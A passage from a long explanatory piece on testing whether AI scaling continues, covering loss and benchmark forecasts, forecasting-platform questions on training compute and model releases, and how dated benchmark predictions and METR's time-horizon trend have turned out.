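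OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast because its method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which nobody can estimate if a small model never solves a problem in thousands of attempts. It sorted the other 149 problems into six groups by difficulty, based on how the smaller models did. Its chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The report describes the predictions for the other groups as almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

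The exclusion is statistically sensible, but it removes the problems on which a larger model is most likely to show an ability that the smaller models lacked. The 15 problems make up 9% of the benchmark, so the overall score could vary by up to 9 percentage points without affecting the forecast.

OpenAI also predicted the average of the logarithms of the model's pass rates on each problem, which isn't the usual HumanEval score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its ordinary average is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9.5%. Two models can have the same average logarithm and very different ordinary scores, so even a perfect forecast of this quantity doesn't determine the score that appears on a leaderboard or in a news report.

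### Back-tests and registered predictions

OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecast internally, but outsiders saw it only with the result. The results from Bhagia, Krajewski, Schaeffer and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* are back-tests, in which researchers leave finished models out of the fit and check how well the fit would have predicted their scores.

A back-test is useful and takes far less compute than training a new large model, but the researchers can see the answers while they choose the formula, the benchmarks and the data. Bhagia's team excluded two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models didn't improve steadily on them. The Apple team fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Both rules are reasonable, and a forecaster could adopt either in advance, but would then have to keep every benchmark or run the rule didn't exclude.

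The choice of method shows how much this matters. Bhagia's team compared four ways of predicting the same two finished models and made task loss their main method largely because it did best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. These are the relative errors for the 13B model:

| Method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss, then accuracy | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Loss on all answer choices, then accuracy | 20.2% | 19.5% |
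| Loss on general web text, then accuracy | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| One step | 7.1% | 22.6% |

If the team had registered a forecast based on general web text, its error would have been about 2.6 points instead of 0.3 on MMLU, and about 2.5 points instead of 11 on ARC-Challenge. The spread between plausible methods therefore reflects the uncertainty of a real forecast better than the error of the most accurate method does.

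### Scores after post-training

All these forecasts concern models before post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score developers can attain after post-training, given the compute used to pretrain the underlying model. They gathered results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models should not exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 70% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

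The team fitted the line to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, later models kept scoring above the old line at the same compute, and the line for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, also moved somewhat. These are the two benchmarks on which pretrained models start well below what post-training can achieve, whereas they start close to it on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro.

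A mathematics forecast therefore needs a date as well as an amount of compute. Without a date, better post-training could raise the score and hide a failure of scaling. Training on leaked test questions could do the same, although Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that it had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

The stability of the other four lines is weaker evidence than it seems. If every new model scored far below the line, the share below it would be 100%, only 2 points above the 98% target. The check therefore detects unexpected progress well but can barely detect stagnation. The team's second measure can detect stagnation, but it penalises a line that is too low about 49 times as heavily as one that is too high. The comparison was also a back-test across time within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so it didn't test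 extrapolation to larger models.

A trained model's score also depends on test-time compute, the computing it uses while answering. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when given much more test-time compute per task than they ever used in training. The same model can therefore get quite different scores with different compute budgets, so a forecast has to specify the budget.

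### A score prediction that would work today

A useful test needs a benchmark on which the rival views predict clearly different scores. In the ten-step example, the difference depends heavily on where the model starts:

| Increase in compute | The law continues | The exponent halves | Progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | 61% | 49% | 37% |
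| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 94% | 92% | 88% |

A forecast with an error of 5 points can separate all three views in the middle row and none of them in the other two rows. In the middle of the curve, a score can also be a more sensitive test than overall loss, since a complete halt changes the loss in the earlier worked example by only 6%. The forecaster should therefore pick a benchmark on which the small models score clearly above chance and the large one is expected to fall well short of a perfect score.

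Existing evidence supports predicting benchmark scores for a pretrained model when the recipe and data mixture are fixed and the model uses no more than about 100 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The benchmark should have thousands of questions, and the forecast should fix the prompt, the scoring format and the number of attempts. An average over several benchmarks is safer to predict than a single score, because some errors cancel. For Bhagia's 13B model, forecasts for the eight individual benchmarks missed by 4.2 points on average, while the forecast of their average missed by 2.8 points (66.4 predicted, 69.1 actual).

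As with loss, the tolerance band should come from practice forecasts on finished models, but for benchmark scores these should use several methods. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found in a simulation that the standard confidence intervals for loss are too narrow in extrapolation, and a score forecast based on predicted loss has the same problem.

The forecaster should register a prediction for the task loss as well as the benchmark score. If the loss falls within its predicted range but the score does not, the conversion from loss to accuracy has failed, and the result is not evidence that pretraining has stopped yielding gains. If both are worse than predicted, the case for a slowdown is much stronger, though the forecaster would still have to rule out a fault in the training run.

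For post-trained models, a prediction about a whole group is more realistic than one about a single system. An example is "Of at least 500 open models released in 2027 and built on pretrained models with about 10²⁴ FLOP, between 1% and 4% will score above 70% on BBH." Because of the lower limit, stagnation would count as a miss, which it does not in Zhang's coverage check. This prediction would test whether models trained with a given amount of compute still reach the expected scores. To test whether more compute leads to higher scores, the forecaster would have to register a second prediction for models larger than any in the original data.

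## How do forecasting platforms test scaling with questions on compute and model releases?

Forecasts of loss and benchmark scores mostly come from people who train models, but anyone can take part on a forecasting platform. The platform publishes a question with written resolution criteria, participants give probabilities or bet on the answer, and someone later decides the outcome. Apart from benchmark questions, most questions about scaling ask how much compute the largest training runs will use or when a named model will come out. These can be hard to resolve because outsiders seldom know how much compute a company used, and a company can give a model any name it likes.

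### How the platforms differ

Metaculus asks each participant for a probability and combines the answers into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Participants earn scores for accuracy instead of trading, and some tournaments pay cash prizes.

Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people trade shares in an outcome. On Kalshi, a Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 23 cents implies a chance of about 23%. A trader who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying.

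| Platform | What participants risk | Who decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Their score | Metaculus administrators |
| Manifold | Play money | Usually the author of the question |
| Kalshi | Dollars | Kalshi staff |
| Polymarket | Cryptocurrency | Holders of a token called UMA, by vote |

Scott Alexander explains how Polymarket settles disputes by vote in *Mantic Monday*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Voters stake tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit them to the winners. Each voter therefore tries to guess how the others will vote, and the truth is usually the easiest guess. The vote went wrong in a market on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine, when a group of traders pushed through a Yes resolution that voters had earlier rejected. Alexander thinks the other disputes he describes arose honestly from ambiguous rules.

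Manifold relies much more than Metaculus on a question's author, who resolves the question and may also have bet on the outcome. Under Manifold's rules, moderators may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but they leave a defensible one alone, even if the case for it is weak. Metaculus doesn't let authors resolve their own public questions.

Alexander lists "Will scaling get us all the way to AGI?" among the important questions that the big prediction markets may be neglecting. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Some questions on the list are hard to resolve, and others would take many years to resolve. Sports bets are easier to settle and more popular, making up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

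### A compute question taken apart

The American research organisation RAND runs a forecasting platform called the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened in September 2025 with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. Participants give separate probabilities for U.S. and non-U.S. developers.

| Part of the question | RAND's version |
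|---|---|
| Headline | Someone trains a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027 |
| Criteria | The model may be of any kind, but its publication date must be 31 May 2027 or earlier |
| Resolution source | The developer's own statement or, without one, Epoch AI's estimate |
| Fallback | If Epoch AI has stopped making estimates, RAND consults experts or other research organisations |
| Fine print | Epoch AI's confidence labels make no difference |
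| Closing date | 1 June 2027, but forecasts made after a qualifying model comes out don't count |
| Grounds for voiding | New information shows that a model published before the question opened had already reached 10²⁷ FLOP |

This meets most of the standards in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, such as defining terms, preparing for edge cases and naming a fallback. Metaculus also turns down most questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Estimating the compute of a training run whose details are secret takes far longer, so a compute question needs a figure that someone else publishes.

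RAND's rules still have gaps. The question's headline is about training, but only published models count. If a company passed 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2027 and kept the model for internal use, as Anthropic does with its most capable system, the answer would apparently stay No.

If a developer discloses nothing, RAND will wait for Epoch AI's estimate, but it sets no limit on the wait and has no rule for later revisions. A revision caused problems for Kalshi in a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The New York Times published one figure within minutes and a higher one the next day. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Kalshi kept to the first figure, so traders who had bet on the correct number lost. If Epoch AI first estimates a model at 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later revises that to 1.1 × 10²⁷, RAND's staff will have to choose which estimate to use.

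The voiding clause sensibly prevents forecasters from earning points for predicting something that has already happened, but it also means a revised estimate for an old model could void the question. When the question opened, the largest known model was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If new information doubled that estimate, the question would be void, even if much larger models had come out since.

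The threshold is also low for a test of scaling. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute would rise from Grok 4's level to 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months, and the question is open for more than 20 months. Growth would have to slow to less than about 1.5-fold a year for the question to resolve No. It could therefore resolve Yes even after a large slowdown, while a No would suggest a severe slowdown in compute or a great deal of secrecy.

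### How earlier compute questions turned out

Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) had a threshold of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and a deadline at the end of 2019. The 68 forecasters gave it a 70% chance, and it resolved No. Their confidence was understandable because OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the compute of the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. As the RAND Forecasting Initiative notes in its background to the newer question, researchers in 2022 put the doubling time for the decade at about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Even GPT-3, in 2020, used only about half of the threshold. Forecasters had overestimated how fast compute would grow, but it kept growing for years, so the No resolution was not an early sign that growth was stopping.

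In Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), forecasters predicted the amount at each of several dates. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Metaculus has resolved the question for two of the dates, at 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Forecasting closed in March 2025. For the date still unresolved, the middle half of the forecast runs from about 6 × 10²⁶ to nearly 10²⁹ FLOP. The bottom of that range is barely above the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and the top is about 190 times that estimate. The range reflects forecasters' real uncertainty, but it is so wide that almost any outcome from near-stagnation to rapid growth would fall inside it.

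Forecasting platforms also ask about spending. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the forecasters' median for one year was about $128 million. The answer was $178 million, which was inside the middle half of their forecast. Higher spending shows that companies expect larger models to be worth the cost, but they could be mistaken.

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) had a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a deadline at the end of 2025. President Biden had ordered developers in 2023 to report training runs above that size. The forecast stood at 90% when Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, probably because President Trump revoked Biden's order that month. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, and resolves it as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear.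 Nobody gets a score in either case.

In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecasters were probably right about compute, but the question also required the government to say so. Metaculus's own checklist advises moderators to avoid questions like this, which depend on someone using particular words, because officials under pressure tend to choose vague ones.

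All these questions test only whether training compute keeps growing, which is the first of the four meanings of "scaling continues". A threshold question can resolve Yes even if the extra compute brings no improvement.

### When the answer is an estimate

Companies rarely disclose training compute, so forecasters are often predicting Epoch AI's estimate of it. Epoch AI labels each estimate by how far off it may be in either direction. The last column below converts those margins of error into time, assuming compute grows fivefold a year.

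| Label | Possible error | True value if the estimate is 10²⁷ FLOP | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ | 8 months |
| Likely | 10-fold | 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ | 17 months |
| Speculative | 30-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁸ | 25 months |

The possible error in a Speculative estimate is longer than the period RAND's question is open. Because RAND ignores the labels, any central estimate above the threshold counts. This rule makes the question easy to resolve but sometimes produces the wrong resolution.

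A forecasting question can be about what is true or about what a named source will report. Metaculus assumes that its questions are about the truth unless the author specifies otherwise, and treats a named source as a way of finding it. For compute, it seems better to make the source explicit. One possible answer in a Manifold market on AI in 2026 is that Epoch AI will estimate a training run above 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so bettors know they are predicting an estimate. The headline of Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* is about the run itself, but the market resolves Yes only if credible media report such a run.

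The way Epoch AI finds large models could hide evidence that scaling has stopped working. To identify candidates from lesser-known companies, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as weaker models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Benchmark scores also feed into some of its Speculative estimates. This is a sensible way to keep a list up to date, but if a company used an enormous amount of compute on a mediocre model without disclosing it, Epoch AI might overlook the model or underestimate its compute. Anyone who then used those estimates to check whether more compute still brings higher scores would be partly assuming that it does.

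A developer's disclosure can settle how much compute a model used, and RAND gives it priority over estimates. Sam McCandlish has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take precedence over any higher estimate for those models. Epoch AI extrapolated its data to project around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic has contributed few of them.

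Drafting errors can also leave gaps between the possible answers. In a Manifold market on the training compute of the best open-weight model, one answer is "3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶" and the next is "3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷", so no answer fits a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Does reinforcement learning count?

Epoch AI's definition of training compute, given in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, is the total for pretraining and fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning. But a developer's statement might cover pretraining alone, and RAND's rules don't specify which figure counts. If a company used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, only the total would pass 10²⁷.

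The choice affects what the question tests. Suppose a company stops scaling up pretraining and puts all its additional compute into reinforcement learning. Total compute stays on trend while pretraining loss stays flat. The question resolves Yes, but critics who claimed only that progress from pretraining was slowing have no reason to change their minds.

Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* is meant to measure how compute is split between pretraining and fine-tuning. It resolves Yes if, before 2026, someone fine-tuned a frontier language model with more FLOP than they used to pretrain it. Fine-tuning includes training on synthetic data and all reinforcement learning. The author foresaw that companies might blend the two stages, in which case the market would probably resolve as ambiguous.

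The author didn't foresee how hard it would be to find the numbers. By January 2026 the deadline had passed, and nobody could tell whether the event had happened. Grok 4 seemed to be the best candidate, but one participant called the evidence from its published figure "pretty weak". The author reopened the market until the end of 2026, as the rules allowed, and will void it if the answer is still unclear. The price after the reopening was 37%. xAI, or any other company with a qualifying model, could settle the market by publishing two numbers about a model it has already trained.

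### Release dates and names

Release questions seem to avoid these problems, because everyone can see whether a product is available. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, reproduces the Polymarket rules for GPT-5's release. They required the model to be open to the general public. An open beta or open waiting list would count, but a closed beta would not. The model also had to be named GPT-5 or be a recognised successor to GPT-4, in the way that GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3. The rules explicitly excluded GPT-4.5.

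That exclusion decided at least one market, a Polymarket question listed by Struct on whether GPT-5 would be out by 30 April 2025. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had called it GPT-5, the question would have resolved Yes, even though the model's training run, loss and benchmark scores would have been the same.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, so the questions with deadlines of 30 April, 30 June and 31 July resolved No, and the one for 10 August resolved Yes. Trading grew as the launch approached, from about $26,000 on the April question to $435,000 on the June one and, according to Struct, $3 million on the August one. By August, traders were mostly betting on OpenAI's launch schedule, which some of its employees already knew. Alexander argues that insider trading makes prices more accurate, even though it hurts other traders. Even if he is right, a more accurate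 forecast of a launch date provides very little evidence about scaling.

The outcome also gave no information about quality, because Polymarket paid the same amount however good GPT-5 was. The headline of Value the Markets' report on the launch, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified*, is closer to what people wanted to know.

Later questions show that writers have to write detailed rules to keep up with product names. For the question on GPT-5.4, Struct records that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 would also count, as would a cheaper Mini or Nano version, but a flagship called GPT-6 would not. The question would therefore have resolved No if OpenAI had skipped to GPT-6 because its next model was unexpectedly good.

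Platforms may differ on whether the same launch counts. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* contract terms name the developer as the source and exclude closed betas, but they count a release to only some paying customers. Polymarket's GPT-5 rules required access for the general public. A model available only on the most expensive subscription would therefore count on Kalshi but might be disputed on Polymarket.

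Traders can't tell why a release is late. The model may have disappointed its developers, or they may have lacked chips, found a safety problem or decided to sell something cheaper first. Participants in Manifold's *If the progress of AI experiences a slowdown before 2030* suggested other causes for a general slowdown, including disrupted supply chains, regulation and political opposition. In mid-2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 before Oct 1, 2026?*, Kalshi traders gave Grok 5 a 14% chance of release before July and an 83% chance before October, which implies about a 69% chance of release in the third quarter. Those prices are useful to a customer planning a purchase, but a limit to scaling and a shortage of chips could produce the same prices.

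Release questions don't directly test any of the four meanings. At most, a launch shows that a company thought the model was worth selling, which is weak evidence about whether the gains repay their cost. A question about a model's size would be more informative than one about its name. Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* links to one such question, which asked whether OpenAI would announce a model before August 2026 that Epoch AI estimated to be at least as large as GPT-4.5. Traders gave it 76%. The answer doesn't depend on what OpenAI calls the model, but it does depend on Epoch AI's estimates, which are uncertain.

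### Asking about the wall directly

Zvi Mowshowitz's Manifold market *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall* resolves on whether, at the end of 2026, it seems that deep learning had hit a wall by the end of 2025. Mowshowitz defines a wall as progress in underlying capabilities having "slowed greatly" compared with the pace of 2021 to 2023. The economic effects of AI don't count. He gives the resolution source as "my evaluation of consensus opinion", with the best available polling if necessary.

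In September 2024 the price was 23%. The idea of a scaling wall got much more attention two months later, when the press reported on Orion.

Several commenters anticipated problems with the market's definition of a wall. One asked whether it would count as a wall if every new model was better than the last but each small gain took much more work and money, and how much more money it would take. The definition doesn't settle this, because it covers the pace of progress but not the work and money required. The commenter was asking about the fourth meaning of "scaling continues", while the market is written for the third, that capabilities keep rising.

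Two traders then argued over whether steady improvement could count as a wall, each defending the reading that favored their own bet. The one betting on Yes pointed out that steady but much slower progress fits Mowshowitz's definition. The one betting on No called that the law of diminishing returns, which isn't what people normally mean by hitting a wall. The first trader agreed about the normal meaning but replied that Mowshowitz had defined the term explicitly. Another commenter wondered how anyone would distinguish "greatly slowed" from "somewhat slowed".

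The first trader read the text correctly. Under the definition, deep learning could "hit a wall" even if every scaling law held perfectly, because those laws include diminishing returns.

On the evidence available in December 2026, No looks much more likely. The best ECI scores began rising faster in 2024, and models improved rapidly in 2026. OpenAI's flat pretraining loss before 2026 is some evidence for Yes, but the market covers the capabilities of AI systems, including gains from post-training. Hindsight also favors No, because after a year of rapid progress, people may remember even a real slowdown in 2024 or 2025 as a brief pause.

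Mowshowitz has published strong views on AI progress, and as the market's author he also has to judge what everyone else thinks. He can still judge this fairly, especially with a poll to support his verdict. But Manifold's moderators won't overturn a defensible verdict, so traders are partly forecasting how he will interpret other people's opinions.

Manifold's *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall* relies on benchmark scores, but its resolution rules seem to be backwards. In January 2027, the author will compare the scores of the best models of 2025 and 2026, and the market will resolve No if there has been no significant progress and Yes otherwise. Progress would therefore lead to a Yes on whether deep learning had hit a wall. Traders had it at 21%, so they were probably betting on the intended meaning rather than the written one. The rules also compare 2026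 with 2025, although the headline concerns a wall between 2023 and 2025. The author leaves "significant" undefined until the benchmarks of 2026 are known, and rules out voiding the market.

Metaculus recommends that question writers imagine giving their question to a clairvoyant, who should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. A question about whether progress slowed "greatly" in 2025 fails this test, because a clairvoyant who knew every benchmark score and training run of that year still couldn't answer it. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrower ones. To test whether scaling has hit a wall, these could cover compute and benchmark scores, but at least one should cover loss, which none of the questions above measures. For example, before Marin's 535B run ended, a platform could have asked whether Marin would report a final loss on Paloma at or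 below the number in its GitHub comment, with Marin's published result as the resolution source.

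## How have dated forecasts of benchmark scores turned out?

In 2021 and 2022, forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on mathematics and exam questions. Their forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate, though too high on one well-known programming benchmark. In 2026, progress on long software tasks was again faster than forecast, though by then the best models' abilities were difficult to measure. All these forecasts specify a score and a date but not the training compute used to reach that score, so they test only whether capabilities rise.

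### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Each question had $5,000 in prizes. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the highest score any AI system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One of the benchmarks, a set of mathematics contest problems called MATH, came from Steinhardt's own research group.

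| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 (short videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was surprisingly bold. On both MATH and MMLU, the actual score was far in the tail of the forecast distribution.

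Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the MMLU miss. The limit is a weak explanation for the MATH miss, because Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% in 2026, but it had reached that level in 2022.

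The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and someone could have cited the miss as evidence that progress was disappointing.

In July 2022, after an hour's exercise with his research group, Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score reached 69.6%, which was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU score was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the same two questions were slightly more optimistic, and Steinhardt judged them a little better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was far outside their range for the second year running. The results cover only two questions, but they suggest that some forecasters had learned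 quickly from the first miss.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise between June and October 2022. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with proven forecasting records) answered questions about several kinds of global risk and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of the four AI questions below.

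| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although they aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all of them.

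The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were especially low. They gave a 5% chance that the score would be above 55% in 2024, and it passed that level in 2023. Many had apparently not taken Minerva into account. They raised their forecasts in later rounds, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts equally accurate overall across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups expected far more progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so they did not underestimate technology in general. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

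After the tournament, the institute planned LEAP, a panel that repeatedly collects experts' predictions of AI progress. Unlike a single round, repeated forecasts can show whether experts anticipated a jump like Minerva's or only reacted to it.

### The forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. The last column compares the actual rise from the starting score with the rise the median forecast implied.

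| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

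The forecasts were good overall, and excellent for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The SWE-bench Verified score fell only 7 points short of its forecast, but that shortfall was about half the predicted gain. Some respondents answered before o3 or worked from an older score, so the last column is only a rough guide to what they expected.

On Cybench, a hacking test, many respondents didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. They also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of attracting scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

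Most of the survey's respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The improvement since 2022 may be due as much to this unusual group of respondents as to any general gain in forecasting skill. However, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as the rest.

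Other forecasters made a larger error on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, predicted a score of 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted in August that the score was 75%. It was still below 85% at the end of the year.

The survey's respondents got the benchmarks right but underestimated revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

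### METR's trend as a standing prediction

A steady trend is a forecast for every future date, even if its authors never register one. The best-known trend in AI capabilities is METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals to complete software tasks and times them, then has an AI model attempt each task several times. The analysis fits a curve of this form to the results:

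Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, though the model usually finishes them much sooner.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). At that point, the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time had fallen from a historical 210 days to about 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

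Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending each rate for a year gives very different forecasts for November 2026:

| Doubling time | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 16 hours |
| 185 days (2024) | 19 hours |
| 135 days (2025) | 31 hours |

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), who relays a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon is 2.5 times the forecast from the historical trend of doubling every seven months, and somewhat above the forecast from 2025's faster pace. A registered prediction that the seven-month trend would continue would have been wrong because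 progress was faster.

The size of that error is much less certain than its direction. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Reaching 40 hours in a year could take anywhere from one doubling to four and a half, depending on where in that interval the true value was. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

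The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. A forecast of the doubling time is therefore easier to settle than a forecast that a model will reach, say, 40 hours by a given month.

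### Harder to measure

The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the statement that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had already added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The historical trend implied a figure of almost exactly 16 hours for November, so the old tasks could have shown that the forecast was too low, but not by how much.

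Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR has tried to keep ahead of the models by adding tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Some of the new tasks require judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast made for the old, automatically scored tasks doesn't cover this kind of work.

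Even within the old tasks, doubling the time horizon doesn't represent the same gain in ability at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily for longer ones. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the horizon had kept growing at its old pace beyond 30 minutes, the underlying ability would have been improving faster than before.

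Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the trend has little to do with real work. Naam compared extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a strong argument against using the trend to predict when AI will take over research jobs, but a weaker one against the trend itself, because METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than ordinary work, and Naam's horizons are estimates from ECI scores, not METR's measurements.

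### One forecaster's predictions for 2026

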